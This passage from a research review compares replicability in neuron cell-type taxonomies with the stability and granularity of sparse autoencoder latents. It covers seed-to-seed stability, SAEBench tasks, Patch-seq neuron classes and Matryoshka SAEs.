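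Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and in SAEs with more active latents, and more overlap after longer training. SAEs with a penalty on total activation were more stable than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest latents. Small dictionaries and a looser test help explain why Leask and colleagues found that 94% of latents matched between SAEs of the same size.

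Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2 and counted how often each latent from one SAE had a close match in the others. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but about half of the latents returned almost every time and about a tenth almost never did. The table compares kinds of SAE on the same layer, where "stable" means returning in at least 95% of runs and "unstable" in at most 5%.

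| SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| penalty on total activation | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

The more stable SAEs tended to reconstruct the activations less well. The effect of dictionary size was less consistent than Paulo and Belrose's results suggest. When Gerasimov and colleagues quadrupled the dictionary, the share of unstable features fell from 22% to 9% in an early layer of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% in a middle layer of Pythia-160M.

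In the main GPT-2 experiment, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, so more training does not remove the problem. SAEs can also reconstruct well without learning the same latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one kind of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction was already close with 5 million tokens, but only 2% of latents were shared. With 50 million tokens, the share was 29%.

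### Unstable latents in a stable space

A latent that does not return is not necessarily noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different SAEs point in different directions but span nearly the same part of the activation space, so two SAEs can describe the same region with different latents.

They reproduced this in a simulation with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time. The latents for the 20 crowded features reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although different runs found similar planes. In such a region, researchers can reasonably report the space but not a list of latents. Similarly, a cell gradient can appear in every dataset while different analyses divide it in different places.

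The unstable latents in GPT-2 fired less often than the stable ones, and many responded to fragments of words, such as "wr" at the start of a word. Silencing them harmed reconstruction less than silencing a quarter as many stable latents. Some of the latents counted in a large dictionary can therefore be both hard to reproduce and individually unimportant.

### Sets of latents that change with the wording

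The set of active latents can be unstable even within one trained SAE. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested how this set changes when a sentence becomes slightly more specific. If latents stood for separate properties, changing "This is a shovel" to "This is a yellow shovel" should add a latent for yellow and leave the shovel latents active.

They built 200 such sequences, adding up to five adjectives to each noun, and recorded which latents fired on the noun itself. Typically, 20% to 60% of the latents active for the plain noun switched off. This share rose as they added adjectives and was often higher in later layers. The number of latents that seem to represent a shovel therefore depends on the sentences a researcher uses to count them.

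Absorption probably explains only part of this, because Matryoshka SAEs, which should reduce absorption, showed similar losses. Many of the lost latents had fallen just below the level needed to fire, so a small change in the activations may have been enough to switch them off. In the middle layers, about 60% of them had been active at an earlier layer, and the network may or may not still have been using that information. The result is a reason not to treat active latents as a simple list of properties, but it is not evidence that another training run would find different latents.

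### A more stable method and its cost

Part of the instability comes from the encoder, which estimates in a single step which latents should be active. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the encoder with a search for the best activations for each input. Its method, ConSDL, then corrects the strengths of the chosen latents and penalizes latents that activate together and point in nearly the same direction.

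Across 36 combinations of model, dictionary size and sparsity, matched latents from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.84. This was 17.6% higher than the average for six kinds of SAE, but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. Agreement between the activations of matched latents was 13.3% higher than for the best SAE.

The search is slow. With 12,288 latents on Pythia-160M, training took about ten times as long per token as for a TopK SAE, and running the finished dictionary took about 22 times as long. Choi and colleagues tested only small models, so it is unclear whether the gains would justify the extra time on a large one.

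Other methods can also improve stability. *Aligned Training* (2026) keeps the encoder but ties each latent's encoder weights to its decoder direction, which made SAEs from different seeds more alike. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several SAEs, kept those that returned most often and briefly retrained the resulting SAE. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE, but this method requires training several SAEs first.

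### How the two kinds of test compare

| | Motor-cortex cells | SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| What differs between datasets or runs | animals, laboratories and measurement methods | usually only the random seed |
| What has to match | clusters, at several resolutions | individual latents |
| What the 0.7 cutoff measures | probability of ranking the right cell higher | cosine similarity |
| Measurements hidden from the algorithm | half of the genes | none |

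Both fields use a cutoff of 0.7, but the two cutoffs are not comparable. A replicability score of 0.7 is fairly close to chance, whereas two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost never have a cosine similarity of 0.7.

The test for cell clusters is harder to pass because the animals, the chemistry and the analysis can all change at once, and any of them could explain why a cluster fails to reappear. SAEs are retrained on identical data, so when a feature fails to reappear, the cause must be how training proceeds from a different random start. The closest equivalent for cells would be rerunning Leiden on the same cells in a different random order.

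Nobody seems to have tried the hidden-gene test on an SAE. A researcher could train an SAE on half the numbers in each activation vector and check how well its latents predict the other half. If splitting a latent did not improve that prediction, there would be little evidence for the split beyond the numbers that produced it.

SAE researchers can use networks with random weights as a control. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained copy of GPT-2, which has learned no concepts. The share of stable latents fell sharply, although the latents could still score highly under automatic labelling. The nearest equivalent for cells is a simulated population with only one type.

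Unlike the motor-cortex study, SAE studies also seldom compare replicability at several levels of detail. Choi and colleagues came close by grouping the latents of a dictionary for an image model and comparing the groups between seeds. On a scale where 1 means as much agreement as there is between two groupings of the same dictionary, ConSDL scored 1 for groups averaging 192 latents, 0.96 for 48, 0.94 for 12 and 0.88 for three. As with the cell clusters, agreement fell gradually as the groups became finer, with no obvious level at which to stop dividing them.

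### Why replication gives only an upper limit

If groups at some level of detail repeatedly fail to reappear in new data or new runs, researchers have good reason not to treat them as separate types or features. But groups can reappear reliably at more than one level, so a replicability score can show that a clustering is too fine, but not that it is too coarse. For example, suppose 100 clusters match perfectly between two datasets. Merging them into the same 50 pairs in both datasets gives 50 clusters that also match perfectly, even if each pair combines unrelated cells.

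The hidden-gene test penalizes coarse clusters because they predict the hidden genes badly. But the number of clusters with the lowest error rises with the sample size, and nearby numbers do almost as well. The limit set by replication can also change, because better data could make a blurred boundary reliable and a better training method could make an unstable latent return in new runs.

Datasets can also agree because they were analysed with the same method. Yao and colleagues clustered all seven RNA datasets separately but with the same software. They used the same kind of score as the whole-brain atlas, with a threshold of 150 for cells and 100 for nuclei. One rule may cut a gradient at a similar point in every dataset. Hiding half the genes does not prevent this, because a gradient usually affects genes in both halves. A temporary state such as stress could pass that test for the same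 reason. The standard packages gave weaker results above about 30 clusters, which suggests that the fine divisions depend partly on the analysis.

SAE training runs that are otherwise identical would agree perfectly if they started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection, had started from the same seed. They suspect that the shared seed contributed to an earlier finding that latents match between neighbouring layers.

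Different methods can also be stable at different granularities. When the dictionary quadrupled in size in Choi and colleagues' image model, an ordinary SAE kept nearly the same latent for golden retrievers, while ConSDL replaced its retriever latent with six, for features such as fur, tails and muzzles. ConSDL's latents were generally more consistent between seeds, but that does not make six the correct number of retriever features. In simulations built from separate features, though, dictionaries that agreed more between seeds tended to be closer to the true one.

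## Whether groups predict properties that were not used to form them

Two datasets can agree because they were analysed with the same method, so a better check uses a property that was not used to form the groups. For neurons grouped by RNA, that property can be shape or electrical behaviour. For SAE latents, it is usually their usefulness for some task or the effect of switching them off.

### Shape and electrical behaviour of somatostatin neurons

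Patch-seq makes this check possible for neurons because it measures RNA, shape and electrical behaviour in the same cell. Gouwens, Sorensen and colleagues (*Integrated Morphoelectric and Transcriptomic Classification of Cortical GABAergic Cells*, 2020) used it to obtain RNA and electrical recordings from 4,270 inhibitory neurons in the mouse visual cortex, and reconstructed the shapes of 517 of them.

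Earlier work at the same institute had sorted these neurons into 60 types by RNA, but only 26 by shape and electrical behaviour. The researchers looked for a set of types that fitted all three measurements:

1. Match each neuron to the RNA type it most resembles, and estimate how likely it is to belong to another.
2. Cluster the reconstructed neurons again, using only shape and electrical behaviour.
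3. Make a graph with a node for each combination of the two labels. Link nodes that share one label, with a stronger link if their cells are easily confused on the other.
4. Run a community detection algorithm on the graph.

This gave 28 combined types, 13 of them somatostatin types. Most combined several RNA types, but the method also split one RNA type into two combined types, one in the upper layers of the cortex and one in layer 5. Another of the 13 contained only three cells, and the researchers warn that it may not be stable.

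The combined types were formed partly from RNA data, so they are not an independent test of the RNA types. A more direct test is whether a classifier can predict a neuron's label from its other properties.

| Label to predict | Properties used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| subclass | electrical behaviour | over 90% |
| RNA type | electrical behaviour | about 61% |
| RNA type | shape | about 40% |
| RNA type | both | 62% |
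| combined type | both | about 78% |

The broad subclasses pass this test easily. The RNA types do worse, but 62% accuracy is far better than guessing with 38 types. The 78% for combined types is less impressive than it looks, because there were only 22 types and the same properties had helped to define them.

Most pairs of RNA types also differed significantly in their electrical behaviour, and the exceptions were mainly closely related types. A neuron's fine type therefore carries some information about its electrical behaviour, although that behaviour is often not enough to identify the type of a single cell.

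### The case for stopping at supertypes

Agmon and Barth compared the 13 combined somatostatin types with the ten cortical supertypes from the 2021 RNA taxonomy. Five supertypes match one combined type each, three match two each, and the other two share one. Only the combined type with three cells has no match.

They take this as a sign that both schemes have found real groups. The result is encouraging, but the schemes are not fully independent, because the same institute produced them and both used RNA.

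Agmon and Barth argue that the supertype is the finest level worth using. They say the purpose of classifying neurons is to reduce complexity, and dividing somatostatin neurons into 73 groups, or even 38, hardly does that. They know of no reported differences in function between the finer clusters. The small RNA differences that separate those clusters could come from dividing a continuous range, or could reflect a neuron's depth in the cortex or its recent activity.

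Agmon and Barth compare classifying cells to classifying plants. Nearly every member of the mustard family has flowers with four petals, four sepals and six stamens, so the flower is a reliable guide to the family. Leaves are less reliable because they can be smaller in the sun and larger in the shade even within one species. Agmon and Barth worry that recent cell taxonomies give too much weight to traits that, like leaves, vary within a type.

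The comparison is helpful, but it assumes that we already know which properties of a neuron correspond to the flowers. Agmon and Barth choose the neuron's role in the network. Neurons of one type should share inputs and outputs and be active at similar times when an animal does something. Testing this requires labeling or silencing one type at a time, usually with specially bred mice. Agmon and Barth list mouse lines that seem to pick out a single supertype, but only for five of the ten supertypes.

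Researchers have not yet been able to test all the supertypes, let alone the clusters inside them, so the lack of known functional differences between finer clusters is weak evidence that none exist.

### What a finer division might still predict

A splitter can reply that two clusters with the same shape and firing pattern may differ in something nobody has measured, such as their location, their connections or their response to a disease. Gouwens and colleagues partly agree. They expect that further work on anatomy, connections and function could change their count of 28, and that other patterns of electric current might reveal differences their standard recordings missed.

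Several somatostatin RNA types are found in layer 5, some near the top and others near the bottom. This fits the splitters' view, but Agmon and Barth would attribute the difference in depth to the local environment. Location alone is therefore not enough to determine whether two clusters are different types.

Connections between neurons could be more informative. Researchers have mapped the wiring of the fly's visual system in detail. *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system* reports more than 700 types there, based largely on connections, whereas an RNA study of the same region found 172. In adult flies, eight types of motion-detecting neuron look like one RNA type, although their RNA differs earlier in development.

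The fly results show that RNA clusters can be too coarse, but they don't support dividing adult RNA data into finer clusters. If eight types have nearly the same RNA in adults, a finer clustering would probably split them in the wrong places. Gouwens and colleagues cite a similar problem in the mouse, where the long-range connections of some cortical neurons followed differences in gene activity within RNA types instead of the boundaries between them.

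A comparable test for the mouse's inhibitory neurons is becoming possible. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* describes a companion study that linked RNA types to neurons reconstructed with electron microscopy, which shows their synapses. The companion study was a proof of concept, so it has not yet shown which level of the taxonomy best predicts connections.

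More recent evidence on electrical behaviour partly supports both sides. Yang (2026), in *Flexible Cellular Phenotypes Retain a Shared Type-Level Organization across Response Regimes*, reanalysed the recordings from Gouwens and colleagues, who had stimulated each neuron with long pulses, brief pulses and a steadily rising ramp of current. Yang measured how much of the variation in the responses each set of labels explained. The coarser labels were the mouse lines bred to mark particular kinds of neuron.

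| Stimulus | Explained by RNA type | Explained by mouse line |
|---|---|---|
| long pulse | 33% | 21% |
| ramp | 39% | 27% |
| brief pulse | 15% | 11% |

More labels nearly always explain more variation, even if they are random. With about 60 types and 4,000 cells, though, random labels would explain only about 1.5%, so most of the advantage is probably real.

Yang then asked whether types that respond similarly to one stimulus also respond similarly to another. Distances between RNA types under the long pulse had a correlation of 0.66 with those under the ramp. For distances between subclasses, the correlation was 0.94, though this figure is imprecise because there were only six subclasses. For the other pairs of stimuli, the correlations at the two levels were much closer to each other. How distinct two fine types appear therefore depends at least partly on which stimulus the experimenter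 uses.

Even a clear improvement in prediction would not prove that the finer groups are separate types. Suppose cells lie evenly along a gradient, and their firing rate rises steadily from one end to the other. If a biologist cuts the gradient into $k$ equal clusters, the cluster labels explain this share of the variation in firing rate:

$$1 - \frac{1}{k^2}$$

Two clusters explain 75% of the variance, four explain 94% and ten explain 99%. Each further division improves the prediction, even though the gradient has no gaps. This matters for real neurons because Scala and colleagues found that electrical behaviour often varies continuously along with RNA. A division that predicts an outside measurement carries information, but showing that it is a boundary requires other evidence, such as a shortage of intermediate cells.

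### Sparse autoencoders of different sizes on practical tasks

The closest equivalent for SAEs is a set of tasks not used in training. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) applied eight measures of SAE quality to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and most comparisons used one layer of Gemma 2 2B. The researchers also tested public SAEs with up to a million latents.

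The probing task tests whether a simple classifier can recognise a property of a text, such as its language or its author's profession, from only a few latents. If one is enough, the SAE has a latent that corresponds closely to that property. The task consists of 35 yes-or-no questions about such properties.

In the concept-removal task, researchers try to remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. They find latents that fire often on biology texts but rarely on ordinary ones, and set those latents to negative values whenever they fire. The removal works well if the model's accuracy falls sharply on questions about dangerous biology but hardly at all on subjects such as history and geography.

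The third task removes a spurious correlation. Suppose a classifier learns to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses. It will partly learn to recognise gender. The researchers switch off the latents most closely tied to gender and test the classifier on a balanced set of people. The score is

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

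where $A_{\text{before}}$ and $A_{\text{after}}$ are the classifier's accuracy before and after the change, and $A_{\text{best}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on profession directly. If accuracy rises from 60% to 81% and the best possible figure is 95%, the score is 0.6.

No dictionary size was best at everything.

| Measure | Effect of a larger dictionary |
|---|---|
| reconstruction | better |
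| how well a language model can describe the latents | better |
| probing | little difference |
| biology removal | no clear trend, and large differences between layers |
| removal of spurious correlations | worse for most designs |
| absorption | worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs |

The descriptions probably improve partly because the latents are narrower. A latent that fires on a single word is easier to describe than one that fires on a broad theme, regardless of which one the network uses.

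Karvonen and colleagues suspect that splitting explains why larger SAEs did worse on spurious correlations. If a large SAE spreads gender over many latents, switching off 20 of them leaves much of the gender information in place. They tried switching off from 5 to 500 latents, and most designs still did worse at the larger size. Another possible cause is that the larger SAEs needed more training text, since every SAE was trained on the same amount.

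### How far to trust these scores

David Chanin, one of the SAEBench researchers, later checked whether the benchmark's scores measure what they are supposed to. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), he trained 35 SAEs on simulated activations built from 16,384 known features, so he could compare each score with how well the SAE had recovered those features.

The spurious-correlation score was an unreliable measure of SAE quality. With 10 latents switched off, it correlated reasonably well with true quality (0.65), but a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 switched off, the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to get worse scores. On a real language model, the score with 500 latents switched off also fell as training went on. A related SAEBench measure, which tests whether switching off one concept leaves similar concepts alone,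 had almost no correlation with true quality when 10 latents were switched off.

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both measures. His simulated SAEs all had 4,096 latents, so he did not test the effect of dictionary size directly. Still, his results remove much of the reason to believe that larger dictionaries are worse at isolating concepts. The finding that larger SAEs show more absorption is better supported, because the earlier first-letter experiments also found it.

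Probing did better, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.76 for single known features when the classifier could use one or four latents. But the version in the original benchmark is noisy. With one latent, a single run can reliably distinguish two SAEs only if they differ by at least about 3.5 percentage points. Using 113 datasets instead of five reduced this threshold to 0.4 points. The original probing results could therefore have missed a modest effect of dictionary size.

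Leask and colleagues had also found that the best size for probing varied by dataset. So far, practical tasks give little reason to call any one size correct.

### The network that draws giraffes

Some interpretability researchers raise the more basic objection that an SAE can produce latents that people can understand and use, even if the network does not compute with anything that corresponds to them.

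In a hypothetical network that draws whatever animal the user names, the early layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and the later layers use only those numbers to draw. An SAE trained on the later layers might well find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might add "fat giraffe". But the later layers have no separate unit for giraffes. If someone set the fifty numbers to describe a unicorn, the network would draw one, even if its training data included no unicorns.

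As with the blue square, the sparsity penalty favours a single "giraffe" latent over up to fifty latents for the giraffe's attributes. The number of latents then depends on how many kinds of animal appear in the data. With 1,000 animals, the SAE could use 1,000 latents for a network that works with fifty numbers.

Intervention does not easily expose the mistake. The giraffe latent's direction is a particular mixture of the attribute directions, so switching it on would set the attributes to a giraffe's values, and the network would draw a giraffe. A probe for giraffes would also succeed, because the activations contain enough information to tell which animal the user asked for. A harder test would be to change one attribute while keeping the others fixed, or to try a combination that never occurred in training. The experiment that changed Tokyo's language and currency while keeping it in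 Japan was a small step toward such a test.

Defenders of SAEs reply that a language model is a different case because it handles a huge range of subjects, and any one passage involves only a few of them. The attributes of animals are irrelevant to most text, so they are sparse across the whole dataset even if all fifty are active whenever an animal appears. The dictionary is also limited in size, so an SAE that has to cover law, cookery and computer code as well may do better to use 50 latents for animals than 1,000.

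This is a reasonable reply, but it makes dictionary size matter more. If the attributes stay in the dictionary because room is limited, a large enough SAE could replace them with individual animals. The larger dictionary would reconstruct the activations well with fewer active latents and have easily readable labels, but it would be a worse guide to how the network draws.

Untrained networks provide a partial check here too. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a trained and an untrained copy of Pythia-1B, a small language model. The SAEs from the trained copy did much better at probing and at removing spurious correlations, but their latents were only slightly easier to describe, much as in the earlier test on GPT-2. Comparing with an untrained network cannot rule out the giraffe problem, though, because the drawing network has learned a lot, but about attributes rather than animals.

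### Sparse autoencoders trained on models of cells

Researchers have begun to train SAEs on neural networks that model cells. A latent in such an SAE can match a known cell type or represent a process that several types share.

In *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, Schuster (2024) trained an SAE with 10,000 latents on a model of human bone marrow cells. Of these, 5,318 fired at least once. Schuster called 908 of them, about one in six, local because they were more active in one known cell type than in all the others, and called the remaining 4,410 global.

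Some of the local latents made biological sense. For example, three kinds of B cell, a type of immune cell, each had their own latent. One global latent followed the development of red blood cells but was also moderately active in some immune cells. When Schuster increased its activation in different kinds of cell, the model predicted changes in genes involved in transporting gases and balancing ions. The SAE can use a single latent for a process that several kinds of cell share, like stress in the earlier example.

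The 5,318 latents are not a count of cell types or biological processes. The model describes each cell with only 20 numbers, and 21 suitably chosen directions are enough to rebuild any set of 20 numbers exactly, even if activations cannot be negative. The SAE used about 186 latents for an average cell, roughly nine times as many as the numbers it had to rebuild, so there are many ways to divide those numbers among latents.

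Schuster's simulations point to the same problem. They generated gene counts in several steps from hidden variables that stood for a cell's core programs. The SAEs recovered the gene counts and the variables just before them almost perfectly. However, individual latents did not represent the original hidden variables, and the SAEs recovered the known variables no better than older methods such as principal component analysis. The latents seem to closely reflect the data the model was given, much as the giraffe latent reflects the animals in its data.

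In a second study, *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) added an SAE with 192 latents to a network trained on recordings of neurons in the visual cortex of living mice, rather than on RNA. The network predicts what a mouse is seeing from the activity of its neurons. Some latents responded mainly to recordings of somatostatin neurons, and others to recordings of Vip neurons, another subclass of inhibitory cell, although nobody had trained the network to tell the two apart.

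Switching off the latents tied to a property also made the network worse at handling that property, so the latents did more than label it. But the network's original activations distinguished the two subclasses slightly better than the SAE did, so the SAE's contribution was to put that information into separate latents. Freeman and colleagues had also picked these two subclasses from 13 mouse lines because they were the easiest to identify.

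Both groups are broad subclasses, which most methods can separate. Researchers could test the finer levels the same way, by training SAEs of several sizes on a model of cortical RNA and checking which latents best predict the shape and firing of Patch-seq neurons. If latents for the ten supertypes predicted these properties as well as latents for the finer clusters, the case for stopping at supertypes would be much stronger.

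## Hierarchical cell taxonomies and Matryoshka sparse autoencoders

Large cell atlases arrange their clusters in a tree with several named levels, so researchers can keep both ten supertypes and dozens of finer clusters. Kleinberg's impossibility theorem doesn't rule out such a tree, because it applies only to a single partition. Matryoshka SAEs similarly train latents for broad and narrow features together.

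### Building levels out of clusters

Researchers usually build a tree of cell types from finished clusters. They average each gene's activity within each cluster and compare these averages between clusters. The textbook method repeatedly joins the most similar groups, as single linkage does. Researchers can then cut the tree at several heights to get the levels.

For the whole-brain mouse atlas, Yao and colleagues instead grouped the clusters by their average activity for 534 transcription factors, genes whose products switch other genes on or off. They ran the Leiden clustering algorithm on these averages at five resolutions between 0.1 and 8. A resolution of 0.2 gave 48 groups, which became the draft classes, and a resolution of 8 gave 240, which became the draft subclasses.

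The researchers compared these drafts with maps of gene activity and images of brain slices. They moved borderline clusters and split or merged some groups, ending with 34 classes and 338 subclasses. This manual work reduced the number of classes by 29% and increased the number of subclasses by about 40%. The two drafts came from separate runs, so a subclass could have had clusters in two different classes. The researchers made the levels nest by putting all of a subclass's clusters in the same class.

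To define supertypes, they ran Leiden again within each subclass, using the genes that differed most there. They then adjusted the results by hand to make supertypes more consistent across subclasses. Agmon and Barth's proposal to stop at supertypes therefore relies on boundaries drawn partly by hand.

The choice of genes also affected the groups. Yao and colleagues had also tried all 8,460 genes that help to distinguish the clusters, but the transcription factors gave groups that agreed better with the known locations and lineages of cells. That is a sensible reason to prefer them, but it means that the match between the upper levels and the brain's anatomy is not fully independent evidence for those levels.

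The broad levels are more reliable than the fine ones. When the researchers held back a fifth of the cells at a time and assigned them to the nearest group average, the median accuracy was 98% for subclasses and 87% for clusters. Both figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers had included the held-back cells when they formed the groups.

### Relationships that do not fit the tree

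Yao and colleagues also sorted the classes into seven "neighbourhoods" of related cells. They kept the neighbourhoods outside the tree because some overlap, and in a strict tree each group can have only one parent.

Other properties do not follow the branches of the tree. Some clusters in many parts of the brain can release both glutamate and GABA, the main chemicals that neurons use to excite and inhibit one another. Clusters that release dopamine or a similar chemical often share a subclass with clusters that do not. A biologist interested in these chemicals would group the same cells differently.

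Time of day is another example. About 1.1 million of the 7 million cells the researchers sequenced came from mice in the dark phase of their daily cycle. The expression of body-clock genes differed between light and dark in many classes, yet none of the 5,322 clusters contained only dark-phase cells. As with stress, adding time of day to the tree would require separate light and dark branches within every affected type. Yao and colleagues conclude that the relationships between cell types are both hierarchical and multidimensional, and that no tree can fully capture them.

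### Five levels in the human hypothalamus

A tree can also combine clusterings made at different resolutions. Tadross, Steuernagel and colleagues (2025), in *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus*, did this for a region deep in the brain that regulates hunger, sleep and body temperature. They used 433,369 cell nuclei from 11 donors and built the tree in five steps:

1. Divide the cells into four broad groups: neurons, oligodendrocytes, astrocytes with their relatives, and all other cells.
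2. Within each group, run Leiden 100 times at each of several resolutions, and combine the 100 results into one consensus clustering per resolution.
3. Fit the consensus clusterings into a tree with an algorithm called mrtree.
4. Merge a cluster with its closest sibling if it has fewer than five strong marker genes, has fewer than 50 cells, or gets more than 90% of its cells from one donor. Repeat this five times.
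5. Join the four trees.

The finished tree has levels of 4, 13, 52, 156 and 452 groups. The top level is the division made in the first step, so the later clustering could not have contradicted it.

The third step is necessary because clusterings at different resolutions do not automatically nest. Half the cells in a fine cluster might come from one broad cluster and half from another. In a tree, each fine cluster must belong to a single broad cluster, so some cells have to change groups, and the result looks tidier than the original clusterings.

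Some branches have more levels than others. One group of neurons at the 52-group level splits into five at the next level and 19 at the finest, while non-neuronal cells have at most four levels. Varying the number of levels helps with tissues where any single resolution is too fine for some cells and too coarse for others.

The depth of a branch still depends partly on the number of cells in the data. The human map has one cluster of AgRP neurons, which stimulate hunger, and it contains 373 cells. An earlier mouse map has five matching clusters, from data with 5,244 AgRP neurons. Tadross and colleagues caution that the difference in cluster counts does not show that mice have more varied AgRP neurons.

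### The Matryoshka loss

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in a fixed order and learns several reconstructions at once. The smallest uses only the first latents, the next adds more, and the last uses the whole dictionary. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues described the method in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. Apart from a term that revives dead latents, their loss is

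$$L = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of sizes. In their main experiment the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. An ordinary SAE has only the last of these five errors. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first 2,048 latents affect all five, while the last 34,816 affect only one.

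Suppose an SAE has a dog latent among its first 2,048 and a labrador latent near the end. The loss discourages the labrador latent from absorbing part of the dog latent's job:

1. With few latents available, the smallest reconstruction improves most if they represent properties that many inputs share, such as "dog".
2. The smallest reconstruction has no labrador latent. If the dog latent is silent on a text about a labrador, this reconstruction leaves out the dog entirely.
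3. The encoder computes each activation once and uses it in every reconstruction. The dog latent cannot fire for the small reconstruction and stay silent for the large one.
4. Since the dog latent is already firing, the labrador latent only has to add what distinguishes labradors from other dogs.

In the earlier example, a parent feature occurs alone on 15% of inputs and with its child feature on 5%, and both features have strength 1 whenever they occur. The SAE has two latents, and the smaller reconstruction uses only the first.

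| | Faithful latents | Absorbed latents |
|---|---|---|
| average squared error, first latent only | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| average squared error, both latents | 0 | 0 |
| average total activation | 0.25 | 0.20 |

When both features are present, the faithful parent latent misses only the child, so the error is 1. The absorbed parent latent does not fire, so the error is 2. An ordinary SAE's loss does not include the first row, and the sparsity penalty favours absorption. If the loss includes the first row and the penalty is $\lambda$ times the total activation, the faithful latents have the lower loss whenever $\lambda$ is below 1.

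An active parent counts toward the SAE's limit on active latents. Bolik and colleagues point out that if every input must have the same number of active latents, switching on a child latent means switching off another. In their main experiment, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues fixed only the average number per input, so some inputs could use more latents than others.

### Results against ordinary SAEs

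Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data with 20 features arranged in a tree, where a child could appear only with its parent. The ordinary SAE showed absorption, as in Chanin and colleagues' simulations. The Matryoshka SAE recovered the directions almost correctly, and its parent latents kept firing when their children appeared. However, the researchers steered its sparsity towards the true average number of active features, which gave it an advantage.

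In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a separate latent for each name and a general latent that still fired on both.

The largest test used SAEs with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40 on Gemma 2 2B. The ordinary SAE used the same rule as the Matryoshka SAE to choose its active latents.

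| | Matryoshka SAE | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| absorption rate for first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than ordinary SAEs and only slightly worse reconstruction, but took about 50% longer to train. At higher L0 values, the language model performed about as well with the Matryoshka reconstructions as with the ordinary ones. Matryoshka SAEs did better on two tests of how well SAEs isolate concepts, but Chanin has since shown that those tests are unreliable. On models trained to play chess and Othello, where researchers know many of the relevant features, Matryoshka SAEs had no clear advantage.

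In a second Matryoshka SAE, with 36,864 latents and an L0 of 32, most of the latents active on a typical token (about 22) came from the first 2,304. A separate SAE with 2,304 latents and the same L0 explained more of the variance than those first 2,304 did. A researcher who needs only one granularity can therefore get a somewhat better reconstruction from an ordinary SAE of that size.

Google DeepMind later used Matryoshka training on a much larger scale in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which includes SAEs for every layer of Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page, Matryoshka training helps SAEs detect more useful concepts and resolves flaws in earlier SAEs. The release makes nested dictionaries widely available, but it is not evidence that their levels match levels in the network. The team has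 moved away from basic research on SAEs, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

### Narrow levels mix correlated features

The small reconstructions that protect general latents can also distort them. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied SAEs with too few latents to represent every feature separately. In one simulation, a second feature appeared on 20% of inputs that had the first feature and 10% of those that did not. With a weak sparsity penalty, the SAE mixed part of the second feature into its latent for the first. This mixing, which they call feature hedging, did not occur when the penalty was stronger or when the SAE had enough latents for both features.

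The parent and child example shows why this happens. A parent latent that has to reconstruct the input alone has an average error of 0.05 if it points exactly in the parent's direction. Tilting it about 17 degrees towards the child lowers the average error to 0.035, because the tilted latent reconstructs part of the child when both features are present and adds only a small error on inputs with only the parent.

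The first level of a Matryoshka SAE is deliberately narrow, so its loss favours the same tilt. The full reconstruction only partly counteracts this. In the example, if the first-level and full reconstruction errors count equally and there is no sparsity penalty, the tilt that minimises the loss falls to about 9 degrees. A Matryoshka SAE can therefore have a "dog" latent that fires on every dog but points slightly towards the breeds most common in the training text.

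Giving the small reconstructions less weight should reduce the tilt, but it also weakens the protection against absorption. When Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues put more weight on the full dictionary, the language model performed better with the resulting reconstructions, but absorption increased. Changing the sparsity penalty involves a similar tradeoff, since a strong penalty encourages absorption and a weak one can encourage hedging.

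Nested training does not solve the replication problem either. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the same useful latents may not reappear when a Matryoshka autoencoder is retrained or trained at a different sparsity level.

### Parents that fire too weakly

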